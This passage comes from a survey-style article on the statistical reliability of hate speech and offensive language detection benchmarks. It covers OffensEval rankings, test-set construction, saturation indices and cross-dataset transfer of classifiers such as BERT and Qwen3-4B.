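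T5's 86.5% may be inflated if it was measured on tweets held out of the training data. In the main tasks of three other contests, Adewumi and colleagues report both development and test scores for T5, and the development scores, which come from data held out in this way, are 6 to 14 points higher. The convolutional network did about equally well on both in all three. A similar gap on HatEval would bring T5 close to the other models, but Adewumi and colleagues do not describe their HatEval split in enough detail to confirm this. T5's HatEval score also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 5 points over three runs.

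There may be some real progress on tweets that resemble the training data. Indurthi and colleagues' best combination in 2019 had an F1 of 71.2% on the development tweets, and BERT scored 77.3% in 2026. If Dang and colleagues used the same 1,000 tweets, this 6-point gain is about three times the standard error of the difference. It is about half the 12-point gap between BERT's score and the winning score of 2019.

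### Is the shifted test the more realistic one?

A defender of the official test could reply that moderators never get posts that match the training data. Slogans spread, people quote or mock them, and a system that treats "build the wall" as proof of hate will fail in use. On this view, the English test exposed a weakness that the Spanish one missed, and reshuffling only hid it again. This is right about reshuffling, because once the hashtag has the same meaning in every part of the data, a system can again gain points by relying on it. The 0.73 is therefore an estimate for more tweets from this mixed collection, not for Twitter as a whole.

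But a shifted test is realistic only if it shifts towards the posts a system will encounter in use. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, made such a shift on purpose. The researchers trained ten models on tweets selected to contain more hate, ran them on 100 million random tweets, and had annotators label 200 high-scoring tweets from each model. HatEval's test set was no closer to ordinary Twitter than its training set. It had the same artificial 42% share of hate and the same two targets, and nobody planned or documented the change in the slogans.

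Reshuffling HatEval changed a single system's score by 24 points, which is also large compared with ordinary drift. *Hatevolution* (2025) tracked the scores of 21 systems over time. On hateful posts, the standard deviation was below 6 points for 18 of them and at most 9 for the other three.

Whether the test was a fair challenge depends on why the labels changed. If the test contained more tweets that quoted or criticised the slogan, a good system should have recognised them, and Fermi deserves credit for doing better than the rest. If annotators labelled the same kind of tweet differently, no system could have learned the new rule from the training data, and the systems that had learned the old rule least well had an advantage in the ranking. Even in the first case, Fermi's method would have to lead on several tests with different shifts before its win counted as evidence of robustness.

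## OffensEval 2019: ranking 104 teams on 860 tweets

OffensEval ran in the same round of SemEval contests as HatEval, but its test set was less than a third the size of HatEval's English one. It used OLID, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset, which Zampieri and colleagues built for the contest from 14,100 English tweets. Two workers on the crowdsourcing site Figure Eight labelled each tweet as offensive or not, and a third settled any disagreement. Insults, threats and any profanity counted as offensive.

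The training split has 13,240 tweets, a third of them offensive. The test split has 860, of which 240 are offensive. In the main task, 104 teams competed on macro F1, and the top ten scored as follows.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.829 | 0.815 | 0.814 | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.806 | 0.804 | 0.803 | 0.802 | 0.798 |

### What 860 tweets can resolve

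The test set has 240 offensive tweets and 620 others, so the winner's macro F1 of 0.829 implies an accuracy between 84% and 88%, depending on how the errors divide between missed offensive tweets and false alarms. If the accuracy was 86%, its 95% confidence interval runs from 83.7% to 88.3%. Recall on the offensive tweets is less certain because it is measured on only 240 tweets. If recall was between 60% and 80%, its margin of error is five to six points.

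Wu, Zheng and colleagues, who placed sixth, report an accuracy of 85.12% and a macro F1 of 80.57% in *BNU-HKBU UIC NLP Team 2 at SemEval-2019 Task 6*. These figures are possible only if the system caught 158 of the 240 offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 46 of the 620 others. Its recall on offensive tweets was therefore 66%, with a 95% interval from 60% to 72%. The 95% interval for its macro F1 runs from 77.6% to 83.6%, which includes the scores of all the top 23 teams.

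Given those counts, catching one more offensive tweet would have raised the team's macro F1 by 0.18 points, and removing one false alarm would have raised it by 0.12. At those rates, the winner's 1.4-point lead over second place amounts to about 8 more offensive tweets caught, or 11 fewer false alarms.

We can't tell from overlapping intervals whether one system is better than another, because both were scored on the same tweets, and many of those were easy or hard for both. A paired comparison uses only the tweets that exactly one system got right. If the systems are equally good, each of these tweets is a coin toss. With *d* such tweets, the gap in correct answers then has a standard deviation of √*d*.

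A gap of 1.4 points in accuracy would be 12 tweets. If there are 80 tweets that only one of two systems classifies correctly, the standard deviation of the gap between them is about 9 tweets, and chance alone produces a gap of 12 or more about one time in five.

| Tweets where exactly one system is right | Standard deviation of the gap | Gap needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.3 tweets | 12 tweets (1.4 points) |
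| 80 | 8.9 tweets | 18 tweets (2.0 points) |
| 200 | 14.1 tweets | 28 tweets (3.2 points) |

Two systems with 86% accuracy would fall roughly in the last row if they made their mistakes independently. Systems built on the same pretrained model should be closer to the first two rows. Placing the winner and the runner-up in this table would require both teams' predictions for every tweet, but a leaderboard lists only scores.

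Macro F1 also depends on how readily a system flags tweets. *Duluth at SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Pedersen, 2019) describes three systems that all had an accuracy of 80%. Two were linear classifiers based on word counts, with macro F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.69. The third flagged any tweet containing one of 563 blacklisted words and scored 0.73, although it labelled slightly fewer tweets correctly (686, against 689 and 690). It caught 128 offensive tweets, while the classifiers caught 80 and 88, but it also wrongly flagged 62 tweets, while they wrongly flagged 11 and 18. The blacklist ranked 57th, at least 18 places above where either classifier would have ranked, since a score below 0.70 would have come 75th or lower. A lower cut-off for flagging tweets might have raised the classifiers' scores in the same way.

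The labels are another reason to doubt the ranking. In the training data, Pedersen found tweets labelled offensive that read only "Ouch!" or "Dont believe the hype", and tweets full of profanity labelled not offensive. The word "shit" appears 278 times in tweets labelled offensive and 31 times in tweets labelled not offensive, although all profanity counts as offensive under the annotation rules. If the test labels have similar faults, a lead of a dozen tweets could depend on which mistakes the annotators made.

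### Luck among many entrants

The top score in a contest tends to overstate the winner's ability, because the winner has probably been lucky. If the systems were equally good and made independent errors, each one's macro F1 on this test would vary with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. On average, the best of ten would then score 2.4 points too high, and the best of 104 would score 3.9 points too high.

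Similarity between the systems reduces this effect, because luck they share doesn't change their order. If one system in every pair is right and the other wrong on 80 tweets, the luck that can change the ranking has a standard deviation of about 1.0 point per system. The top scorer among ten equally good systems would then, on average, score 1.5 points above the group's mean by luck, and the top scorer among 104 would score 2.5 points above it.

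Ten equally good systems of this kind would spread over about 3.0 points from first to last, and the actual top ten spread over 3.1. Luck alone could therefore produce a table much like the one above. This does not prove that the ten systems were equally good, because they are the top of a larger field, which narrows the spread of their scores.

Teams could also enter more than one system. Pedersen submitted three and was ranked by the best one. A team with three equally good systems gains about 0.8 points this way, which is more than the gap between fourth and ninth place.

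Training also adds variation. Neural networks start from random numbers and see the training examples in random order, so the same code gives a slightly different classifier each time it runs. Adewumi and colleagues trained each of their models on OLID three times and report the standard deviation of macro F1 on development tweets.

| Model | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.4 points |
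| RoBERTa | 0.8 points |
| T5 | 1.4 points |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 1.5 points |

Two runs of T5 would typically differ by about 2 points, which is more than the winner's lead, although this is a rough estimate from three runs on the development tweets, not the contest's test set. A team that enters a model it trained only once cannot tell whether it got a good run or a bad one. Wiedemann, Yimam and Biemann (2020), in *UHH-LT at SemEval-2020 Task 12*, dealt with this by averaging ten runs when they compared two versions of RoBERTa for the next year's contest.

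### What the ranking does support

Large score differences are still meaningful. The organisers' support vector machine scored 0.690, 14 points below the winning team, NULI. Chance typically shifts the gap between two similar systems by only a tenth of that amount. NULI used the smaller standard version of BERT with nearly default settings and trained it for two passes through the data. Seven of the top ten teams, including NULI, used BERT.

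BERT's advantage over other neural networks is less certain. The organisers' convolutional network scored 0.800, enough for tenth place, and a team that combined convolutional and recurrent networks without BERT came fifth. Later papers ran the same types of model on the same 860 tweets, which helps to separate the effect of the model from the effect of each team's tuning.

| Macro F1 on the OLID test | Organisers and winner (2019) | Rosenthal and colleagues (2020) | Adewumi and colleagues (2022) |
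|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.829 (BERT) | 0.816 (BERT) | 0.817 (T5), 0.803 (RoBERTa) |
| Convolutional network | 0.800 | – | 0.785 |
| LSTM | 0.750 | 0.681 | 0.795 |

The middle column comes from *SOLID* (Rosenthal, Atanasova and colleagues, 2020). A pretrained model came first in all three papers, which is better evidence than any single ranking, although all three use the same test tweets. LSTM scores vary by 11 points from paper to paper, while the gap between a good older network and BERT is 2 or 3 points. How carefully someone builds an older network can therefore matter more than whether they use BERT instead.

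Rankings on the smaller subtasks are even less reliable. The subtask on whether an offensive tweet has a target used 240 tweets, of which only 27 were untargeted, so misclassifying one of those 27 lowers recall on that class by nearly four percentage points. The team that won this subtask used hand-written rules with a keyword list and came 76th in the main task.

### The 2020 test and the jump to 0.92

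In 2020 the organisers ran the contest again with new English test tweets, and the best macro F1 rose from 0.829 to 0.920. Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 12*, suggest that a much larger training set helped. The set, SOLID, contains nine million tweets that four models trained on OLID had labelled.

Results from Rosenthal and colleagues, who include several of the organisers, suggest that scores rose because the test changed. When they trained BERT on OLID alone, it scored 0.816 on the 2019 test and 0.922 on a larger version of the 2020 test. Adding SOLID to the training data changed these scores to 0.809 and 0.923. Wiedemann and colleagues, who won the 2020 contest, did not use the SOLID labels. When they trained the smaller standard BERT only on OLID tweets, it scored 0.910 on the contest's test. The 2019 winner had used the same type of model, so about 8 of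 the 9 points gained between the two contests came without a newer model or more labels.

The new test was easier because of how the organisers selected its tweets. They picked tweets that their four models classified as offensive and had people check the labels. They then added 2,500 tweets that the models classified as inoffensive, without having anyone check those labels. A tweet could enter the unchecked group only if BERT, one of the four models, gave it at most a 20% chance of being offensive, so any similar classifier was almost certain to label it inoffensive too.

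The effect on the scores can be calculated. The organisers' table gives 3,897 test tweets, but *XD at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020) counts 3,887, and the class shares that Wiedemann and colleagues report fit the smaller number. On that count, 1,080 tweets were offensive and 2,807 were not. The checked group therefore contained 1,080 tweets that people confirmed as offensive and 307 that they judged inoffensive after all. A program that simply repeated the four models' choices would make 307 false alarms and no other errors:

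F1 (offensive) = 2 × 1,080 / (2 × 1,080 + 307) = 0.876
F1 (not offensive) = 2 × 2,500 / (2 × 2,500 + 307) = 0.942

A system that simply agreed with the models used to select the test would have a macro F1 of 0.909. The median score among the 81 ranked teams was 0.9088, so about half the teams did no better than that system. The winner scored little more than 0.01 above it.

The errors of Wiedemann and colleagues' BERT model fit this explanation. It wrongly flagged about 275 inoffensive tweets as offensive. If it flagged none of the 2,500 tweets that people hadn't checked, all of these errors were among the 307 tweets on which people had overruled the selecting models, and it flagged about nine in ten of those.

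Rosenthal and colleagues also divided their version of the test into easy tweets, on which the four models were confident, and hard ones. BERT trained on OLID scored 0.983 on the easy tweets and 0.557 on the hard ones. A list of 22 curse words scored 0.936 on the easy tweets and 0.580 on the hard ones, slightly better than BERT on the latter. The division exaggerates BERT's weakness because BERT's own confidence helped define which tweets were hard. But the results suggest that a score above 0.9 on the whole test mostly reflects recognition of profanity.

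The 2020 test set had more tweets, but the ranking was no clearer because the scores were closer together. The winner scored 0.9204 and the runner-up 0.9198, a difference of about two tweets. The top 59 teams scored within 0.02 of one another.

The 2020 contest also had a Danish task, with a test set of 329 comments, 41 of them offensive. If a system caught 70% of those 41, its recall would have a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. The organisers ranked 38 teams on this test, and the top three macro F1 scores were 0.812, 0.802 and 0.792.

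Wiedemann and colleagues chose their 2020 entry by its performance on the 860 tweets of the old OLID test, then trained the final system on those tweets as well. This was legitimate because the contest would be decided on a new test. Combinations of another model, ALBERT, did slightly better on the new test (0.9225 against 0.9204), so the system chosen using the old test was not the best one, though the difference is too small to mean much. If later developers choose their models in the same way and then report the score on the 860 tweets, that score will be too high.

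### Later records on OLID and HateXplain

In 2022, Adewumi and colleagues still treated the 2019 winner's score of 0.829 as the best, and they described their T5 model's 0.817 as close to it. A gap of 1.2 points on 860 tweets is too small to show that T5 is worse than BERT. It is also what one would expect if the 2019 winner had been somewhat lucky, since a later team would need similar luck as well as an equally good method to match the score. In these results, at least, scores have not climbed steadily as teams reused the test.

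The same paper reports a much larger improvement on HASOC 2020, another contest whose main task was to separate offensive posts from harmless ones. T5 scored 91.1, against a previous best of 51.5. Adewumi and colleagues attribute the gain to replacing an LSTM with a pretrained model, but their other results make that unlikely. Their own LSTM scored only about 2 points below T5 on OLID and 4 points below it on HASOC 2021, and T5 fell short of the existing record on both tests. A gain of 40 points on one test and none on two similar ones suggests that the old and new HASOC 2020 scores come from different test posts or different scoring methods.

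Such comparisons can spread through web pages that collect published scores. One of these pages, HyperAI's *Hate Speech Detection On Hatexplain*, covers HateXplain, a set of 20,000 posts labelled normal, offensive or hateful. It lists the dataset's original BERT with an accuracy of 0.690 and a macro F1 of 0.674, and a newer system, XG-HSI-BiRNN, with an accuracy of 0.742. But Wizwand's *Hate Speech Detection on HateXplain Muslim-focused (test)* lists that same accuracy for XG-HSI-BiRNN on a subset of posts about Muslims. The five-point improvement in HyperAI's table therefore comes from comparing scores on two different tests. On the subset, the best version of the new method scored 75.1% and ordinary BERT 69.2%, so there may be a real gain, but only for posts about one group.

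The highest figure, a macro F1 of 85.13 for a system called X-MuTeST, appears in Wizwand's *hate speech detection* list and is 18 points above the original BERT. The entry does not give the number of classes. The most likely explanation for a jump of this size is that "offensive" and "hateful" were merged, which would count every confusion between the two as a correct answer. Two researchers who reviewed part of the three-class test in 2025 judged 17% of its labels problematic, so a system scoring 85 on all three classes would probably have to reproduce many of those labels.

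Other recent scores are much closer to the original. The 2025 classifier whose errors those researchers reviewed was right on 69% of the test posts, the same as BERT when the dataset appeared. Wizwand's *hate speech classification* list has accuracies of 68.6% and 72.4% for two other systems. If these scores all use three classes and the original test split, the best gain is about 3 points. On some 1,900 posts, that gain would be statistically significant if exactly one of the two systems compared was right on a fifth of the posts, without correcting for how many systems researchers have tried.

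### A saturation index for the two contests

Akhtar and colleagues propose a single number for how far a leaderboard has lost its ability to separate the best systems. With *s*₁ as the top score, *s*₅ as the fifth and *n* as the number of test items, the calculation is

SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]
R = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE
saturation index = exp(−R²).

The index is near 1 when the top five scores are close together relative to the noise, and near 0 when they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call values of at least 0.7 high and values of at least 0.9 very high. They use the best score so far in place of a true ceiling, so a benchmark can get a high index while its best systems still make many errors.

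None of their 60 benchmarks is a hate speech dataset. They chose text-only tests of language models from developers' reports and widely cited papers, then added others to cover more types of test. But the formula takes only three numbers and works with F1 scores, so it can be applied to OffensEval.

| Saturation index | OffensEval 2019 | OffensEval 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| With √*n*, as published | 0.95 (very high) | 0.99 (very high) |
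| With the full *n* | 0.25 (low) | 0.63 (moderate) |

The choice between √*n* and *n* determines whether the 2019 ranking counts as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues chose √*n* to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating their results, but this treats 860 tweets as about 29. Using *n* has the opposite weakness here, because it ignores how many entrants competed for the top five places. Both versions also ignore that all systems labeled the same tweets, which a paired comparison would use. The 2020 ranking is more saturated than the 2019 one under both versions, despite its larger test set.

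In a regression on all the recorded properties of the 60 benchmarks, age and test size were most consistently associated with the saturation index. The effect of age was modest. Of benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend in the average index was not statistically significant on its own. After adjustment for age, the number of citations was no longer significantly associated with saturation. Benchmarks with private test data were no less saturated than public ones, but only four benchmarks had private test data.

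Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated optimisation against a fixed test pushes scores together, but acknowledge that they cannot identify the cause from their data. Scores on older benchmarks would also become high and similar if models simply got better at the task. The age effect is therefore weak evidence for adaptive overfitting, and the OffensEval rankings show that saturation can occur without such overfitting. Their top scores were already this close together when the organisers first published the results, before anyone had used either test twice.

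## Training on one dataset and testing on another

Even a clear lead on one test, such as NULI's 14 points over the organisers' support vector machine at OffensEval, may hold only for tweets collected and labelled in the same way. Researchers check this with a cross-dataset test, in which they train a system on one dataset and score it on the test split of another. A system's home score is its score on the test split of the dataset it was trained on, and its away scores are its scores on other datasets.

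### Reducing different labels to two classes

Labels rarely match across datasets, so before testing a system on a new dataset, researchers have to reduce each labelling scheme to a positive and a negative class. They have done this in three ways for the Davidson tweets alone. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) counts only the hate speech as positive. *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck, 2019) counts the offensive tweets as positive too. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados) removes the offensive tweets from the data.

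| Davidson tweets | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gröndahl and colleagues | Hate speech | Offensive, neither | 6% |
| Swamy and colleagues | Hate speech, offensive | Neither | 83% |
| Antypas and Camacho-Collados | Hate speech | Neither | 25% |

(The paper by Swamy and colleagues gives 77%, but by their own counts that is the share of offensive tweets alone.)

The choice of what to count as hate also matters for OLID. Antypas and Camacho-Collados counted its offensive tweets as hate only if they targeted a group, which left 1,142 of 4,640 tweets labeled as hate.

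### How far scores fall

Gröndahl and colleagues compared four types of classifier, from logistic regression on short character sequences to the neural network of Zhang and colleagues, on one set of Wikipedia comments and three sets of tweets. When they trained and tested all four types on the same dataset, the macro F1 scores differed by at most 7 points, whichever dataset they used. They then tested each system, trained on the data from its original paper, on the other three datasets. The systems scored between 0.70 and 0.86 on the datasets they were trained on, but none of the 18 scores on other datasets was above 0.51. The researchers concluded that the training data and labelling criteria matter more than the type of model.

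The scores on datasets other than the training one are so low that poor recognition of hate can't be the only explanation. If the test splits have the same class shares as the full datasets, a program that flags nothing would get a macro F1 between 0.41 and 0.49, higher than 12 of the 18 scores. On the Wikipedia comments, three networks trained on tweets scored 0.11 to 0.14, close to the 0.10 of a program that flags everything. The comments average 84 words and the tweets 20, so the difference in length alone may have caused the networks' errors.

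Swamy and colleagues used a stronger model, BERT, and only Twitter data. They used the Waseem and Hovy, Davidson and OLID tweets, plus the Founta dataset of about 100,000 tweets labelled hateful, abusive, spam or normal. Scores from training and testing on the same dataset are in bold.

| Macro F1 (0 to 100) | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
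| Trained on Waseem and Hovy | **87.6** | 53.0 | 58.2 | 59.8 |
| Trained on Davidson | 69.3 | **93.5** | 91.6 | 68.5 |
| Trained on Founta | 60.5 | 75.6 | **93.4** | 74.5 |
| Trained on OLID | 62.7 | 73.1 | 91.6 | **77.4** |

Comparing scores along a row is misleading because the tests differ in difficulty. BERT trained on OLID scored 77.4 on OLID and 91.6 on Founta because Founta is an easier test. Comparing scores down a column keeps the test fixed and compares systems trained on other datasets with the one trained for that test. On Founta, the system trained on OLID trails the one trained on Founta by only 2 points.

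Measured this way, the losses run from 2 to 41 points and average 18. Yin and Zubiaga summarise them as 2 to 30, which understates the largest losses. All the losses above 30 come from the system trained on Waseem and Hovy's dataset. Only 17 of its 1,972 racist tweets were still online when Swamy and colleagues downloaded it, so BERT had learned to detect little except sexism. Among the other systems, the largest loss is 27 points.

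Swamy and colleagues suggest that training sets with more abusive posts transfer better, but their results support this only in part. Training on Davidson, which has by far the largest share of abusive posts, works best for the Waseem and Hovy test set. But it does no better than training on OLID for the Founta test set, and 6 points worse than training on Founta for the OLID test set. Yin and Zubiaga also cite a study in which the datasets with the fewest abusive posts transferred best. Overlapping search terms may matter more. When Swamy and colleagues searched the Founta tweets for the terms used to collect OLID, they got about 6,600 hits.

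Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021), in *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize across datasets?*, found that the choice of model, its test score on the dataset it was trained on and the category of abuse best predict how well it performs on another dataset. Models generalize better for toxic, abusive and offensive language than for hate speech, probably because particular words often identify the first three.

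### What a drop can mean

Distribution shift lowers scores in cross-dataset tests even for systems that nobody tuned on the test posts, so the drop that researchers often take as a sign of overfitting may have another cause.

A difference in the share of hateful posts can produce a large drop in score even when a system's error rates stay the same. Suppose a system catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others on every dataset. If 33% of the posts are hateful, its macro F1 is 85. If 6% are hateful, as in the Davidson data under the strictest mapping, its macro F1 is 70.

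Whether a prediction counts as an error can also depend on how the labels of the two datasets are matched. Gröndahl and colleagues took two networks trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and tested them on Davidson tweets labelled offensive but not hateful. One network flagged 77% of these tweets and the other 64%. Every flag was an error under their mapping of the labels, but would be correct under the mapping that Swamy and colleagues used a year later.

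In another experiment, Swamy and colleagues trained BERT on OLID and tested it on the other datasets. It flagged 97% of the abusive tweets in Founta but only 43% of the sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy. Sexist tweets often contain no insult, so OLID's labeling rules may not cover them. OLID also contains few sexist tweets for a model to learn from. A search of its 14,100 tweets for sexist terms found only 55 hits. The experiment doesn't show how much the labeling rules or the lack of training examples contributed to the lower figure.

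*DEFVERIFY* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) tested whether written definitions predict transfer between six datasets. For each dataset's definition, it recorded which groups can be targets, whether dominant groups such as men and white people count, how a post has to refer to the group, and what the post has to incite. Models did not transfer better between datasets with similar definitions than between datasets with different ones.

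Labelling could still be a cause, because models often failed to follow the definition of their own training dataset. The Measuring Hate Speech dataset counts dominant groups as possible targets, but models trained on it missed hate against men. Of the 528 training posts that mention men, only 120 are labelled hateful. DGHS, a dataset of posts written for training classifiers, excludes white people as targets, but models trained on it flagged attacks on them. Two datasets with the same written definition can therefore follow different rules in practice.

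The measure also leaves out false alarms, since Khurana and colleagues counted only how many hateful posts a model found on other datasets. Models trained on DGHS had by far the best results, finding 90% of Davidson's hate speech and 95% of HateXplain's. But 54% of the DGHS posts are hateful, which may lead a model to flag too much.

### Hard splits within one dataset

The causes are easier to separate when some of them are kept fixed. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) does this for language. It describes a system trained on OLID and tested on a dataset in English, French and Arabic, with a design that measures the performance lost by changing datasets separately from the performance lost by changing languages.

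In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) kept the labelling scheme fixed by working within one dataset at a time. They trained a language model on the posts and extracted its internal representation of each post, which is a list of numbers. Posts that the model treats as similar have similar lists. They used these lists to group the posts into clusters, then moved neighbouring clusters containing 10% of the posts into the test split, keeping the share of each class the same in both splits. They then trained new models on the remaining posts.

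On 22,317 Reddit comments, four models had an F1 of about 82 on the hate class with a random split. With the clustered split, it was mostly between 0 and 25, below the 32 that flipping a coin would give. On HateXplain, the clustered split lowered macro F1 by about 36 points, to the level of guessing or below. Models trained on the same posts did about as well as usual on a random held-out sample of HateXplain, so poor training data doesn't explain the drop. Splits made with one model's representations were also hard for the other models.

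A system can therefore fail badly on posts from the same collection, even when the labelling scheme and the share of hate stay the same. But the clustered split is close to a worst case. The model whose representations were used for clustering had already been trained on the labels of every post, including those that became test posts. In one HateXplain split that the researchers plotted, the test posts lay between the hateful and harmless regions, where the labels were mixed and some may be doubtful. Züfle and colleagues expect such splits to underestimate performance in real use, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how much of an ordinary cross-dataset drop comes from fitting to the training posts.

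They also looked for visible properties that made a split hard. On HateXplain, models lost more performance when the training and test posts shared fewer words (a correlation of −0.51). On Reddit, the only significant factor was how many categories of hate keywords were under-represented in training (0.47).

### Do leads at home hold up away?

Researchers need at least two systems trained on the same dataset and tested on the same other datasets to see whether the one that scores higher on the training dataset also scores higher on the others. Few papers make this comparison, but it can be calculated from published tables.

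Antypas and Camacho-Collados list each model's scores on 12 Twitter test sets after training on the single dataset that suited it best. For two pairs of models, the same dataset suited both models in the pair best. One pair is BERTweet, a language model pretrained on tweets, and a support vector machine. The other is RoBERTa and TimeLMs, a version of RoBERTa trained further on tweets. Gröndahl and colleagues provide a third pair, the network of Zhang and colleagues and an LSTM.

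| Training dataset | Better system at home | Lead at home | Average lead away | Away tests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | BERTweet, over support vector machine | 9.3 points | 8.7 points | 11 of 11 |
| Waseem's second dataset | TimeLMs, over RoBERTa | 1.4 points | 0.9 points | 7 of 11 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Zhang's network, over LSTM | 5 points | −5.7 points | 0 of 3 |

BERTweet's lead is almost as large when the models are tested on datasets they weren't trained on, and it appears on every one of them, as it should if the gain is real. But all the test sets consist of tweets, so the lead may partly reflect BERTweet's earlier training on tweets. TimeLMs's lead was too small to mean much even when the training and test data came from the same dataset, where the test set had only 329 tweets.

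The reversal in the last row may only reflect how often the two networks flag posts, rather than a gain specific to one dataset. Zhang's network flagged 77% of the offensive Davidson tweets, and the LSTM flagged 64%. Five of their six scores on datasets they weren't trained on are lower than a program that flags nothing would get. A fair comparison would require adjusting both cut-offs first so that the networks flag the same share of posts.

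Antypas and Camacho-Collados also trained five models on all their datasets combined and tested them on new tweets, which they collected and an expert labeled. The models ranked in the same order on the new tweets as on the average of the 12 home tests, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. But the new test has just 171 tweets, 20 of them hateful. When the researchers trained the same models on smaller, balanced samples, the top three models on the home tests ranked in reverse order on the new tweets. The samples also differed in size from model to model, which makes that home ranking hard to interpret.

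Other results are mixed. After Arango and colleagues removed the leaks from two systems, one led the other by 6.5 points on the Waseem and Hovy tweets, but they tied on HatEval. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) compares classifiers built on large models that turn text into lists of numbers. On two datasets of implicit hate, Jasper and Stella did best when trained and tested on the same dataset, but NV-Embed had the best cross-dataset results. Larger models generally transferred better.

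The most consistent pattern is that a large lead from a better pretrained model carries over to other datasets. There is little evidence that a lead of a few points does, and most published improvements are that small.

### Many training datasets and large language models

Training on many datasets is an obvious way to keep a system from learning the quirks of one. Antypas and Camacho-Collados found that TimeLMs averaged 70.7 over the 12 tests when trained on all the datasets, and 61.0 when trained on the best single one. Variety helped even without more data, since the model scored 64.0 when trained on only 1,146 tweets drawn from all the datasets. But the 70.7 and 64.0 don't measure performance on unfamiliar datasets, because the combined training data include tweets from every dataset in the test.

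In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open large language model with four billion parameters, on 36 English datasets rewritten as questions and answers. They then trained nine more versions, each without the training data of one test dataset. For comparison, they also gave the questions to the original Qwen3-4B and OpenAI's GPT5-mini, without fine-tuning either model.

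Across all 17 tasks, leaving the target dataset out of training lowered the average score from 70.3 to 56.4. Many of these tasks require a dataset's own list of subcategories, which a model can hardly predict from other datasets. The drop is smaller on the five main yes-or-no tasks.

| Macro F1 | Qwen3-4B, prompted | Fine-tuned without the target dataset | Fine-tuned on all datasets | GPT5-mini, prompted |
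|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI 2018 (misogyny) | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 | 70.9 |
| EDOS (sexism) | 66.7 | 76.0 | 83.7 | 73.0 |
| HASOC 2019 | 71.5 | 70.3 | 76.7 | 72.7 |
| HatEval 2019 | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 | 66.8 |
| OffensEval 2020 | 80.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 | 89.7 |
| Average | 67.4 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 74.6 |

The average loss is 5 points, compared with 18 for BERT in 2019. This suggests real progress, but the newer model was trained on 35 other datasets and BERT on only one. Without a version of BERT trained on the same 35, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the language model and how much from the variety of the data.

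The AMI result may also be inflated. HatEval reused tweets from misogyny contests, probably including AMI, so leaving out AMI's training data while keeping HatEval's might leave some AMI tweets in training.

HatEval is the exception in the table. Qwen3-4B did slightly worse after fine-tuning on HatEval's training tweets than with prompting alone, which fits the mismatch between the dataset's training and test labels. GPT5-mini, which was not fine-tuned on those tweets, scored 66.8, slightly above the contest's winning score of 65.1. On the other four tests, the model fine-tuned on the target dataset beat GPT5-mini by 3 to 11 points. The fine-tuned model would rank higher on any of those four, even if GPT5-mini is better suited to posts labelled under different rules.

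*xList-Hate* describes a compromise between fine-tuning and prompting. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a post, such as whether it targets a protected group, uses a slur, or quotes hateful language without endorsing it. A small decision tree then learns from one dataset how to turn the answers into a label. Because the tree's only input is the ten answers, it can adapt to a dataset's labelling rules but can't memorise phrases from the posts.

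Fine-tuned models scored higher than the checklist method when the training and test data came from the same dataset, though their lead shrank as the models got larger. The checklist's scores dropped less on other datasets, partly because they started lower, so comparing the scores on those datasets is more informative than comparing the drops. The checklist matched or beat fine-tuning on those datasets for several training sets and models, but not all.

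## What models learn from the way the data were collected

Dataset artifacts, such as the link between "football" and hate in the Waseem and Hovy tweets, arise from how researchers look for hateful posts. They search for keywords, choose topics that attract abuse or download the posts of known offenders, and each method can tie harmless words to the hateful label. For example, if researchers collect tweets on whether women should commentate on football, many of those tweets will be sexist, and few other tweets in the dataset will mention football. The word "football" will then predict sexism in that dataset, even though most tweets about football are harmless.

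### The words most strongly tied to abuse

In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) compared six datasets. They reduced all labels to "abuse" and "no abuse" and ran the same simple classifier, FastText, on each dataset with ten-fold cross-validation. They also counted how many abusive posts contain a word from a lexicon of abusive words. They call these posts explicit abuse, as opposed to implicit abuse, which relies on stereotypes, jokes or sarcasm.

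| Dataset | Posts | Sampling | Abusive | Explicit, as a share of abuse | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | 312,737 | Random, with abuse added | 9.6% | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Founta (Twitter) | 59,357 | Random, with abuse added | 14.1% | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Razavi (mixed sources) | 1,525 | Random, with abuse added | 31.9% | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Warner (mixed sources) | 3,438 | Focused | 14.3% | 51.3% | 71.8 |
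| Waseem (Twitter) | 16,165 | Focused | 35.3% | 44.4% | 80.5 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | 15,000 | Focused | 58.1% | 32.7% | 70.4 |

Implicit abuse should be harder to detect, and F1 does fall as the explicit share falls, except on the Waseem tweets. To find out why, Wiegand and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how common abuse is among posts with a word and among all posts:

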